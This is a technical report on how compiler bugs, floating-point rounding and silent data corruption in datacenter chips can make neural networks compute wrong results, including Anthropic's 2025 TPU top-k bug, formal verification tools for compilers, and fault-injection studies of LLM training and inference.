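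The bug affected the step after the network has computed a probability for each possible next token. Claude normally picks a token at random according to these probabilities, but only from the most probable ones, whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.99. Finding the most probable tokens is complicated on Google's TPU chips, because the model is spread over dozens of them and each holds only some of the probabilities.

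In an earlier problem, which appeared in December 2024, the most probable token occasionally disappeared from the list when the program should always have picked it. The cause was a mixture of number formats. Anthropic's models computed the probabilities in bfloat16, but the part of the TPU that processes them works natively in single precision. Google's compiler, XLA, may therefore carry out some operations in single precision to save time. The "allow excess precision" setting, which is on by default, controls this.

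Extra precision can make two parts of a program disagree. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.401, which bfloat16 rounds to about 0.4004. If one operation finds the maximum in single precision, and another keeps only the tokens whose bfloat16 probability is at least that high, the top token is dropped. This example is simplified, but the disagreement in Anthropic's program was of the same kind, and Anthropic added a workaround.

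In late August 2025, engineers rewrote this part of the program to remove the mismatch. They believed they had fixed the root cause, so they also removed the workaround. They didn't know that the workaround had been hiding a second, more serious bug in an operation called approximate top-k.

Approximate top-k finds the k most probable tokens quickly by accepting a few errors. TensorFlow offers such an operation, with a default target of finding 95% of the correct entries. The errors should affect only the least probable of the selected tokens, which matter little. Because of the compiler bug, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong candidates, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

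| Model | Evidence that the bug affected it | Anthropic reversed the change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Confirmed | 4 September |
| Claude Opus 3 | User reports that fitted the bug | 12 September |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Suspected, but Anthropic could not reproduce the bug | Later, as a precaution |

The bug affected only Anthropic's own service, not the versions of Claude that Amazon and Google offer. Anthropic does not state how many answers were wrong. A widely reported figure, 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, refers to another bug, which sent requests to the wrong servers. A third bug, also on TPUs, sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The three bugs overlapped, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause.

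The compiler bug was also hard to find because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after top-k, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic found that a small program that triggered the bug on TPUs gave correct results on CPUs. The company's usual tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single wrong token. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

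Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with an exact version, which had become fast enough to use, and moved more of the surrounding operations to single precision, accepting a small loss of speed. It also worked with the XLA team on the compiler and promised more sensitive tests, some of which would run continuously on the live service. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn's criticism that the published test for the compiler bug printed its results without checking them automatically.

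The two bugs raise different problems for a proof. In the first, Anthropic concluded that XLA had applied its precision setting as intended. A proof that the compiler meets its specification would not have helped, because the specification allows the extra precision. The second was a compiler error whose effect was unrelated to the size of a rounding error, so no bound on rounding would cover it. Both bugs occurred in code that runs after the network, so the program could choose the wrong token even if a theorem about the network's scores was true of every answer Claude gave in those weeks.

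Such bugs may be common. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes testing ptxas, which produces the final machine code for NVIDIA's GPUs, on randomly generated programs. After three days, the tests had found 40 programs that ptxas translated incorrectly, and a week later about 80. Some of these probably share the same underlying bug, and random programs are not neural networks, so the counts do not measure how often real models are affected. But many of the failing programs could be reduced to fairly ordinary sequences of instructions.

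### Proving the rewrite rules

One remedy is to prove that each of the compiler's rewrite rules is correct. XLA's algebraic simplifier, one of its optimisation stages, has 175 rules. Its developers check them with ordinary tests and often restrict a rule to simple cases to avoid mistakes. For example, one rule merges the padding of an image into the convolution that follows, but it excludes a more complicated kind of padding because, as the developers wrote in a code comment, they chose not to think about that case.

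Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TensorRight*, built a tool that proves such rules automatically. The main difficulty is that a rule has to hold for arrays with any number of dimensions, and a check on arrays with few dimensions can mislead. Suppose a program takes the first half of an array along each dimension, then sets to zero every entry whose indices are all at least 1, counting from 0. A second program takes every other entry along each dimension instead of the first half, then applies the same zeroing step. For a list, both programs keep only the first entry, so they agree. For a table, both also keep the rest of the first row and column, where their entries differ.

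TensorRight calculates the largest number of dimensions it has to check for each rule. If a rule fails for an array with more dimensions than that, the failure depends on only a few of them, and removing one of the others leaves a smaller counterexample. So a rule that holds for every number of dimensions up to the calculated number also holds for any larger number. An SMT solver checks the cases up to the calculated number, for arrays of any length along each dimension.

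Of the 175 rules, Arora and colleagues could express 121 in TensorRight's language and proved 115, 108 of them in less than a second each. They also proved a version of the padding rule that covers the case the developers had avoided. The most important gap is that the language cannot express a group of 29 rules that change how an array is laid out, for example by turning a table into a single list.

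TensorRight's proofs cover arrays of real numbers, integers and logical values, but not floating-point numbers. To prove a rule that rearranges a sum, TensorRight shows that both sides add up the same collection of values. This is enough for real numbers, but a floating-point sum depends on the order of addition too. TensorRight's logic would also allow 0.3 − 0.1 to be replaced with 0.2, although this changes the program's output. The proofs apply to the rules as Arora and colleagues restated them, not to XLA's actual code, and they do not cover the later stages that generate code for the chip.

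Proofs over the real numbers are still useful, because if a rewrite preserves the network's exact function, a certificate for the original network in real arithmetic also holds for the rewritten one. The rewritten program's rounding errors must still be bounded, including those in constants that the compiler calculated in advance. Chen and colleagues leave verifying these numerical deviations to future work.

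Proof assistants such as Coq can handle rules that TensorRight cannot. Arora and colleagues note that the tensor language ATL has Coq proofs that hold for arrays of any shape and cover layout changes. ATL's developers later added a verified compiler from ATL to simpler imperative code. But people have to write these proofs by hand, and ATL also treats array entries as real numbers. Verified compilation is further ahead for ordinary programming languages, since the C compiler CompCert has had a machine-checked correctness proof for years.

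### Checking the hand-over to an accelerator

For a specialised chip, or accelerator, the compiler can replace a whole layer with one built-in operation. The program then consists of a few commands that configure the chip and start it. If a command contains the wrong size or address, the chip computes something other than the layer. Proofs that graph rewrites are correct do not cover this step.

*Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (Gaonkar, He and colleagues, 2026) presents Bolt, the first framework that checks such a replacement against a formal model of the hardware. Its main example is a linear layer on FlexASR, a speech recognition accelerator. The compiler's description of the layer has five loops, but the chip uses 28 because it splits the matrix into blocks, distributes them over parallel units and moves data between several memories.

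A user of Bolt first rewrites the software version until its loops match those in the hardware. This rewriting took 29 steps for this layer. The user then states which location in the chip's memory corresponds to each entry of the software's arrays at each stage. An SMT solver checks that these statements hold and that both versions produce the same output. The check took 104 seconds for a reduced version of the layer. Gaonkar and colleagues also verified pooling operations on FlexASR and convolutions on a second accelerator.

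FlexASR uses its own number formats, and in Bolt the solver treats operations such as multiplication in these formats as unknown functions. It assumes only that the same inputs give the same result, so Bolt does not reason in full about either real numbers or floating point. One of the rewrite rules replaces a multiplication of real numbers with the chip's multiplication, as if the two were equal. The proof therefore shows that the chip combines the right numbers in the right places, but it does not cover rounding.

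The user has to trust these rewrite rules and trust that the real chip behaves like the model. Each proof holds only for particular array sizes, because the solver cannot handle the address calculations for arbitrary sizes. Bolt would be most useful against configuration errors and much less useful against a backdoor that exploits rounding.

### One definition for running and proving

TorchLean, by George and colleagues, aims to reduce the number of translations rather than check each one. A developer defines the network in Lean, the language with computer-checked proofs, using commands similar to PyTorch's. TorchLean turns this definition into a single graph, which both the verifier and the program that runs the network use.

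Every operation in the graph has a precise mathematical definition, which ONNX lacks. The definition doesn't fix the number type, so the same graph can represent several functions. With real numbers, it is the function in a typical theorem. With single-precision numbers, it is a program that rounds after each operation. With intervals, it computes the bounds that a verifier needs. A proof can then relate these versions to each other, which is difficult if each exists only in a different tool. Other verifiers, such as those based on CROWN, can still search for a certificate, which Lean then checks against the graph.

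TorchLean is the only one of these approaches that explicitly includes floating-point execution. It has an executable version of single-precision arithmetic and a separate model of rounding for proofs. Users can therefore state a theorem about the rounded network, but they must still prove it for each network. TorchLean's definition of attention also includes the mask that determines which tokens the model may use, so a wrong mask no longer counts as an implementation detail.

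The guarantee becomes weaker when a network has to run fast, because on NVIDIA GPUs TorchLean calls kernels from outside Lean for matrix multiplication, convolution, attention and many other operations. George and colleagues treat these as "runtime interfaces, not as silently verified code". The same applies to the compiler that produced the kernels and to the GPU itself. A developer who trains a network in PyTorch and imports it also has to trust the import. TorchLean makes these assumptions explicit, but a theorem about its single-precision graph applies to a GPU's outputs only if the kernels round the same way as the graph or the proof allows for the difference.

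## How often does datacenter hardware return wrong results unnoticed?

Every guarantee described so far assumes the chip carries out each operation correctly. Neither a rounding bound nor a batch-invariant kernel protects against a processor that returns 0 when the answer is 156. Large data centres contain such processors, all of which passed their manufacturers' tests.

### How a chip can miscalculate without an alarm

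An arithmetic unit is a network of transistors. In each clock cycle, signals travel through the network, and at the end of the cycle a register stores whatever has arrived. A defect can hold a signal at 0, or slow it down so much that it arrives too late. The register then stores a wrong digit, and the program keeps running with the wrong value.

To prevent late signals, designers make the clock cycle slightly longer than the slowest signal needs. This timing margin shrinks when the supply voltage drops, the chip heats up or the transistors age. A chip with a small defect may therefore work at one combination of voltage, temperature and clock speed and fail at another, even though both are within its specification. An article on the blog Computer Architecture Today attributes silent data corruption to manufacturing defects, defects that develop with age, and timing differences between chips.

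Factory tests cannot rule out such faults. A multiplier for single-precision numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs. Trying them all at a billion pairs per second would take almost 600 years, and that covers only one voltage, temperature and clock speed. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) states that manufacturers often regard more than several minutes of testing per chip as impractical.

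Error-correcting memory does not detect calculation errors, because it protects a number only after the chip has computed it. The memory calculates a few check bits from the number's digits, stores them with it, and checks that they still match when the program reads the number again. If a digit changes in storage, the check fails. But if an adder returns 9 for 5 + 3, the memory calculates check bits for 9, and the check succeeds. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes how a wrong sum from the matrix unit of NVIDIA's H100 GPU passes through protected caches into protected memory without an alarm. Detecting the error requires a check on the calculation itself. Duplicate circuits would provide one, but according to Mitra and colleagues, they would more than double the area and energy of the parts concerned.

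### From one faulty core to whole fleets

Facebook, now Meta, began investigating silent data corruption in 2018 and published a case study in 2021. One of the company's programs calculated the size of each compressed file before unpacking it, and skipped files of size zero. Some non-empty files went missing. According to the engineers' account, quoted in the blog post *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), they traced the losses to a machine with clean error logs, and then to core 59 of its processor. This core always calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156, but correctly gave 142 for 1.1^52.

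The engineers reduced the failing program from 430,000 lines to a 60-line test. When they added a test for the fault to the company's regular checks, more machines failed it, according to Facebook's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021).

In the same year, Google's engineers described similar processor cores in *Cores that don't count* (2021) and called them "mercurial". They found a few such cores per several thousand machines. In one case, a correct change to a software library made servers use some rare instructions more often, and a data-analysis program began to return wrong answers. The errors always came from the same few machines. Another core encrypted data incorrectly. Decrypting the data on the same core returned the original text, but decrypting it on any other machine produced gibberish, so a check that encrypts and decrypts on the same core would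 miss this fault.

Alibaba published the first precise count in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tested more than a million processors in 28 data centres over 32 months, and 361 per million caused silent data corruption. Every processor design in the fleet had some faulty processors, at rates from 8 to 929 per million, and the rates were no lower for newer designs than for older ones.

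Google's latest figures are higher. Mitra and colleagues estimate that 5,000 chips per million turn out defective during their lifetime, whereas the industry expects at most 100 to 500. Many of these chips only cause crashes, which people notice, but about 1,000 per million silently return wrong results. The rate of such silent faults ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, with no clear improvement over four generations. Meta reported a similar rate in July 2025, about one fault per thousand devices, and put the rate for random bit flips, such as those from cosmic rays, at one per million.

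The estimate of 5,000 is uncertain because Google replaces most defective chips without a full diagnosis. It sends fewer than one in ten back to the manufacturers, who could not reproduce any fault in 36% of the returned chips, so some of those may be healthy. But Mitra and colleagues regard their figures for silent corruption as a lower bound, because further testing has repeatedly found defective chips that earlier tests missed. Alibaba's lower rate may also be due to its tests. Wang and colleagues used the chip maker's test programs, which cannot detect some known faults, and reported only processors whose faults the maker confirmed.

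Most defective chips are wrong only occasionally. Google inserted checks into thousands of training jobs on AI accelerators it knew were defective. The median chip produced one wrong result about every 45 days of checked running time. For defective CPUs running test programs, the median was one about every 51 days.

### How often does a training run meet a faulty chip?

Training a large language model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so faults that are rare on any one chip occur regularly during a run. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta attributed six of them to silent data corruption, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). The same paper cites Google's estimate of one such event every week or two for its Gemini models.

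In a later Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. The figure for Llama 3 was 1.4%, but it covered a narrower category of errors. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, traced all 37 interruptions to seven machines, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta also had to deal with silent corruption when it added AMD's GPUs to a fleet that had used only NVIDIA's, so the problem is not specific to one manufacturer.

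Meta's counts include only errors that interrupted training. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has also looked for errors that didn't. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its use of AEGIS, a system that checks calculations during training. In 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the 18 incidents had caused a visible failure.

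The rate for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs follows in three steps:

1. 35 million GPU-hours divided by 18 incidents is about 1.94 million GPU-hours per incident.
2. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs runs for 240,000 GPU-hours per day.
3. 1.94 million divided by 240,000 is about 8.1, so the cluster would have one incident roughly every eight days.

The same calculation for Llama 3, with 16,384 GPUs over 54 days, gives the first row of this table:

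| Training | Events counted | GPU-hours per event | On 10,000 GPUs, one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, interruptions | 6 | 3.5 million | 15 days |
| ByteDance, all incidents | 18 | 1.9 million | 8 days |
| ByteDance, visible failures only | 3 | 11.7 million | 49 days |

ByteDance's eight days is close to Google's one or two weeks, so the order of magnitude is probably right. Google's figures for individual chips also fit. Among 10,000 accelerators, about ten would be defective, and if each produced a wrong result once every 45 days, the cluster would produce one every four or five days. This is only a rough check, because the median is a poor guide to the worst chips and operators remove defective ones when they find them.

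The agreement is partly luck, however. Google doesn't give the number of chips behind its Gemini estimate, and the other counts measure different things. Llama 3 had about three times as many visible failures per GPU-hour as ByteDance. Some of the difference may be because ByteDance screens its GPUs strictly before training and used AEGIS to remove faulty ones early. Some may also be chance, since the counts are only three and six events.

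Incidents at ByteDance fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to removing faulty GPUs. That is plausible, but a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in ten even if the rate were constant.

### What the counts leave out

To save time, AEGIS checks only a sample of the matrix multiplications, and it does not cover some simpler operations. Other checks found one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred outside the part of the network that AEGIS covers. Another GPU triggered six warnings within a month, but offline tests could not reproduce a fault. Lei and colleagues accept that they may have missed other faulty GPUs.

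Engineers may also mistake a hardware fault for a software bug. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the second ByteDance study, describes a GPU that corrupted a value used to divide data among parts of a model. The program crashed a few lines later because two arrays no longer matched in size. The code at that point was correct, so the error message misled the engineers. When compiling failure statistics, engineers can easily count such a crash as a software failure.

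Some figures are too broad to measure how often hardware returns wrong results unnoticed. Zheng and colleagues mention 6,096 "implicit errors" at ByteDance in three months, alongside the rates for Llama 3 and Gemini. The number comes from a table in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), where 5,506 of these errors are jobs that stopped making progress and 442 are slowdowns. Only 148 involve NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation), and software bugs or bad data can cause those too.

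All these GPU counts come from training. A robustness certificate concerns inference, the use of a finished model, and none of these studies gives a fault rate for inference. Faults may be harder to notice during inference because there is no training curve to watch. Meta warns that one persistent fault can give wrong results to thousands of users.

ByteDance's average rate would mean one incident in about 220 years for a single GPU. That average is misleading for a network that runs on one chip, because the incidents come from a few defective GPUs that fail repeatedly. Most chips would never cause a problem, but a defective one might cause one within weeks.

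### Faults that depend on the data

Zheng and colleagues examined 23 GPUs with confirmed faults, 13 found during training and 10 in offline tests that used real training workloads. When the researchers reran the workload that had exposed each fault, failure rates ranged from every repetition to as few as one in 100 million.

Whether a GPU fails depends on the operation, the number format and the values. In tests of four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication, single and double precision each failed on three, but both 16-bit formats worked on all four. Zheng and colleagues suggest that longer formats need larger circuits, with more places for a defect.

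Hardware errors can also affect 16-bit formats. Lei and colleagues found a GPU on which one matrix unit made errors when multiplying bfloat16 numbers, while the ordinary arithmetic units beside it gave correct results for the same inputs.

Lei and colleagues repeated one matrix multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. Where the correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. They estimate the error rate at two in a billion. This must be the rate for individual numbers within the matrices, because 920,000 repetitions are too few to measure such a low rate for whole multiplications. When they rescaled the inputs, the errors appeared only within certain ranges of values.

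Some faults depend on temperature. On one of Alibaba's processors, a test failed only above 59 °C, which is within the normal operating range. Several days of testing at lower temperatures produced no error. Wang and colleagues also describe a processor with a faulty core that failed only when the other cores were busy. The cores did not share the faulty component, but they shared a cooler, so the busy cores heated the faulty one.

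In Alibaba's tests, most bit flips in floating-point numbers affected the significand rather than the sign or exponent, so many of the errors were small. About 80% of the single-precision errors changed the result by less than 5%, and 99.9% of the double-precision errors changed it by less than 0.02%. But even a 1% error in single precision is more than 100,000 times the unit roundoff, so the rounding bounds that Murray and others subtract from a margin do not cover it.

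The usual monitoring data don't reveal which chips are faulty either. Zheng and colleagues compared defective GPUs with healthy ones and found no abnormal temperatures or clock speeds, and no link between the faults and the memory's error counts. They conclude that memory was not the source of the corruption in their cases. Lei and colleagues did find one case in which a number changed by a single bit between being written to a GPU's memory and being read back. Error correction should have caught this but did not report it.

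### When do the faults appear?

The three fleets differ widely in how many defects their operators found before putting the machines to work:

| Fleet | Share found before deployment | What the share refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, processors | 90% | Processors that failed the chip maker's tests |
| Google, one server platform | 12% | All defective machines, including those that only crashed |
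| ByteDance, GPUs | 25% | GPUs with confirmed silent corruption |

Alibaba's 90% is probably too high. Wang and colleagues used the same test programs before and after deployment, so the figure leaves out any defective processors that those programs could not catch. Google found 59% of its defective machines in other ways, through suspicious crashes and checks built into its software. If only machines found by testing count, Google's share before deployment rises from 12% to 30%. Google's figure also covers only a few days of testing after installation and leaves out defects found earlier.

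At ByteDance, another 25% of the faults appeared within two months of deployment, 10% within six months and 40% (about nine of the 23 GPUs) after about a year. Once a GPU started to fail, its error rate usually rose.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the cause is wear, not faulty manufacturing. According to the manufacturer's analysis, heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Mitra and colleagues attribute early failures at Google to manufacturing defects that worsen with use, because the failures occur long before a chip should wear out. The date of a failure alone cannot settle its cause, since a defect may also exist from the start and remain unnoticed until a particular workload triggers it. Testing chips only on delivery is not enough in any of these cases.

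### How many defective GPUs do tests find?

To look for a faulty GPU, operators usually take machines out of service and run diagnostic programs or artificial workloads on them. Published estimates of how well this works seem to contradict each other. Lei and colleagues give a detection rate of about 70%, which they take from Wan and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues write that synthetic tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs. The detailed results are as follows:

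| Test | Source of the figure | Defective GPUs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Offline diagnostics in production | Wan and colleagues, cited by Lei and colleagues | about 70% |
| Vendor's diagnostics | Lei and colleagues | 2 of 8 |
| Vendor's hardware tools | Zheng and colleagues | 30% |
| GPU-Burn, a stress test | Zheng and colleagues | 20% |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for sensitive inputs | Zheng and colleagues | 37.5% |

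Lei and colleagues' own result is therefore much closer to Zheng's than to the 70% they cite. Chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall from 70%, because tests that detected 70% of faulty GPUs would find two or fewer out of eight only about 1% of the time.

Lei and colleagues blame the selection of the GPUs, since all eight had passed strict tests before they entered the training cluster. Suppose a fleet contains 100 faulty GPUs and the tests detect 70. The operator removes these, leaving 30 with faults that the tests are bad at finding. Running the same tests again on these 30 would detect far fewer than 70% of them.

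The same effect may have lowered Zheng's figures. The percentages in their comparison are all multiples of one fortieth, which suggests that the sample was the 40 defective GPUs their diagnosis system, SDCHunter, identified in production. Such a sample would exclude GPUs that ordinary tests had already removed.

But selection may not explain the whole gap. Screening can only remove GPUs that are already faulty, and most of the faults in Zheng's study appeared after deployment. If those faults were new, earlier tests could not have filtered out the ones that are easy to detect. The tests also differ, and Lei and colleagues do not describe the GPUs behind the 70%. On this evidence, offline tests may find most of the faulty GPUs in an unscreened fleet, but they find only a minority of those that cause trouble during training.

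Running longer tests, or more of them, helps only to a degree. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress testing to identify the machines behind a single error. In one Alibaba environment with tens of thousands of processors, 560 of the 633 test programs never found a fault. Monitoring can also hide faults. When Zheng and colleagues added detailed monitoring to two defective GPUs, the GPUs' error rates fell, probably because the monitoring changed the program's timing.

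Hardware that passes a test can also fail later. After a diagnostic tool reported a memory fault in a GPU, Lei and colleagues restarted the GPU, and it passed every offline test. The silent corruption returned a month later, and the tool reported the same fault again.

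## What do hardware faults do to a model?

The same defect can leave a model unharmed or ruin it. Much depends on how large the numerical error is and whether later calculations shrink or spread it.

### One flipped bit in one number

Besides its significand and exponent, a single-precision number has one bit for the sign. The number 0.5 is 1.0 × 2⁻¹. The format adds 127 to every exponent before storing it, so −1 becomes 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping one bit of 0.5 has these effects:

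| Flipped bit | Result |
|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the significand | 0.50000006 |
| Highest bit of the significand | 0.75 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 1 |
| Second-highest bit of the exponent | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

The first flip changes the number by about one part in eight million, twice the unit roundoff. Ordinary rounding in a long sum can cause a larger error. A robustness certificate with a comfortable margin would probably still hold. The last flip multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸, and if that value reaches the scores, no realistic margin would be large enough.

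*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for flipping an exponent bit in bfloat16, which has the same eight exponent bits. If these bits are numbered from 0 to 7, starting with the lowest, flipping bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2^(2^j), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same factor. The rule holds as long as the values before and after the flip are finite and not extremely close to zero.

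Every number below 2 in absolute value has a 0 in the highest exponent bit, and most weights and intermediate values are that small. Flipping that bit usually makes them enormous. Values from 1 up to 2 become infinity or NaN. For example, 1 becomes infinity and 1.5 becomes NaN.

Other formats limit the damage. Half precision has five exponent bits, so a flip can change a number by a factor of at most 2¹⁶, or 65,536. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so a flip changes it by at most 128 steps.

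### Training on machines known to be defective

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, a language model predicts the next token, and the *loss* measures how wrong its predictions are. The backward pass calculates the gradient, or how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. A program called the optimiser then adjusts the parameters. An error in any of these calculations can corrupt the parameters and affect every later step.

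The most realistic evidence comes from *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, which studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. The study paired each one with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both. The compiler kept the order of operations the same, so healthy machines produced identical results down to the last bit, and any difference had to come from a fault.

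In the first experiment, the researchers compared the two machines' outputs after every attention and feed-forward block, then replaced the defective machine's values with the correct ones. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors, and some wrong values were hundreds of times too large. On the worst machine, almost 3% of the attention values in the forward pass were wrong. On the machine with the fewest errors, they appeared in only one part of the backward pass, in fewer than one in 100 trillion values.

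The gradient as a whole changed much less. When the researchers corrected only the parameters after each step, the error in the gradient was at most 5.1% as long as the gradient itself, and it stayed below 2% on 12 machines.

Without corrections, the loss stayed almost identical to that on the healthy machine, but the parameters drifted apart. On one machine, the model did not drift for 450 steps, then began to drift quickly. Models on most machines drifted at similar speeds, although some machines made errors far more often than others. The researchers conclude that a fault merely pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface determines how fast the paths separate.

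A fault that changes the course of training does not necessarily make the model worse. The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an already trained model with seven billion parameters, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most defective machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's, and the faults changed no more answers than shuffling the training data differently did. The exception was a model that scored 0% on a reading test called CosmosQA, where the healthy machine's model scored 90.79%. Its loss had jumped near the end of training, leaving no time to recover. Random guessing would have scored better than 0%, so the model had presumably stopped giving valid answers.

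Three of the researchers later varied the training conditions on 12 defective machines. With a moderate learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, the final loss on the worst machine was only 0.17% higher than on a healthy one. With a rate ten times as high, the loss was clearly worse on five machines, and one run diverged. Using the lower rate has a drawback, however, because the healthy machine achieved its best result at the higher one. The early phase of training was the most vulnerable. When training at the high rate started from a healthy model saved after 2,000 steps, the largest increase in loss was 0.05%.

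In this follow-up, one machine trained the standard model without a single error, but training a wider model on it eventually produced NaN. Skipping the steps with NaN did not stop the run from diverging.

All these machines had failed a test, so the results may not apply to defects that tests miss. Each model was also trained entirely on one defective machine, whereas a large cluster would combine that machine's errors with results from thousands of healthy chips.

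### Faults injected during training

Defective machines are rare, and researchers cannot choose which errors they make. *Fault injection* gives them that control, because they corrupt the values themselves.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, trained models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters in bfloat16 on a single GPU. They flipped a bit in the input of a matrix-multiplication instruction and restored it immediately after, so that only that calculation went wrong. In runs of 1,000 steps on the smallest model, flips in the sign or significand had no noticeable effect on the loss, while flips in the upper exponent bits raised the loss or produced NaN.

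Almost all the lasting damage came from the backward pass, where an error goes directly into the gradient. Developers usually limit the gradient's length ‖g‖ to a maximum τ by multiplying a longer gradient by τ/‖g‖. This *clipping* contains most errors, but if a fault makes the length infinite, the factor becomes zero and the whole gradient disappears. The optimiser then continues in the direction of earlier steps. In a cluster that combines gradients from thousands of GPUs, one such fault could waste the work of all of them for that step.

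The damage also depended on how often the fault occurred. For one harmful combination of bit and calculation, the loss after 1,000 steps was 7.38 with a fault in every step, 4.77 with a fault in one step in ten, and 4.33 with a fault in one step in a hundred. With a fault in one step in a thousand, or about one per run, the loss was 4.30, the same as without faults.

In longer runs of 10,000 steps, Altenbernd and colleagues injected a fault about once every 100 steps and kept it active for one to five steps. The faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61 for the smallest model, from 3.25 to 3.37 for the middle one and from 3.26 to 3.34 for the largest. Fault-free runs reached the higher losses 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps on average. The researchers selected especially harmful bits and calculations, and their fault rates, which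 they describe as stress tests, were far higher than those in real clusters.

Xia and colleagues examined which parts of a model are most sensitive. Their main finding concerns attention, which lets each token use information from earlier ones. The model computes a *query* for the current token, and a *key* and a *value* for each token it can draw on. The better the query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the current token receives.

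One study injected faults while training SmolLM2-135M and NanoChat-GPT-124M, which have 135 million and 124 million parameters. In 1% of the training steps, it corrupted 100,000 numbers in one part of the model by flipping four random bits in each. In the forward pass, faults in the attention values and the feed-forward layers caused large jumps in the loss, but later training mostly repaired the damage. Faults in the queries and keys hardly affected the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end of training.

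The initial effect is small because the softmax function turns the matches between queries and keys into shares between 0 and 1, so even a huge error cannot produce a huge output. But the token receives information from the wrong places, which distorts the following updates. The pattern was the same when the researchers injected faults in a tenth as many steps or in a different layer.

These results seem to conflict with Altenbernd's, in which faults in the forward pass did almost no lasting harm, but Xia and colleagues corrupted far more numbers at once and could detect much smaller effects. The final losses of their fault-free runs differed by less than 0.0005, whereas Altenbernd's baseline varied by 0.006 between random starting points.

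In the backward pass, sensitivity varied much less between parts of the model. Gradients are mostly very small numbers with many zeros in their exponent bits, so by the rule above a bit flip is likely to enlarge them. When Xia and colleagues injected faults into Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, corrupting ten numbers at a time raised the final loss by 0.017 and 0.023 respectively. Corrupting 100,000 at a time made training fail completely.

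### Faults in a finished model

During inference, a calculation error no longer changes the parameters, but a flipped bit in a stored weight affects every answer until somebody reloads the model. Huang, Di and Li (*Not All Errors Are Equal*, 2026) studied both cases, flipping one bit per trial. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (*ReaLM*, 2025) simulated a chip that makes timing errors because its voltage is too low. Liu and Chen (*Rotated Robustness*, 2026) flipped random bits throughout the stored weights of a small model.

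Two of these studies measure *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Study | Fault | Model and task | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | One flip in an intermediate value or a weight, half precision | Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B on 13 tests | Average accuracy down by up to 4.25 points in multiple choice and 5.01 in mathematics and programming |
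| Xie and colleagues | Random flips in the 32-bit sums of 8-bit products, in one component | OPT-1.3B, predicting text | Perplexity up by 18.54 |
| Xie and colleagues | The same, in another component | LLaMA-3-8B, choosing how a text continues | Accuracy down by 7.64 points |
| Liu and Chen | Flips in 0.03% of the bits of 8-bit weights | OPT-125M, predicting text | Perplexity above 100 in 26 of 500 trials |

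Huang's averages don't show how much the harm from a flip depends on which bit flips. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, Phi answered 84.00% of the questions correctly without faults, but only 62.79% with a flip in the highest exponent bit while the model processed the prompt. If flips in the other 15 bits did no harm, the average over all 16 would be 82.7%. Huang and colleagues measured 82.71% for random flips at that stage, so the highest exponent bit may account for nearly all of the loss.

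The harm a fault does also depends on when it occurs and how long it lasts. In a multiple-choice test, the first token of the answer decides the result, so later faults make practically no difference. In mathematics and programming, a damaged weight usually did more harm than a wrong intermediate value because the damaged weight affected the whole answer. Xie and colleagues also found that faults did more harm while a model processed the prompt than while it generated the answer. The model stores the keys and values it computes for the prompt and uses them for every later token.

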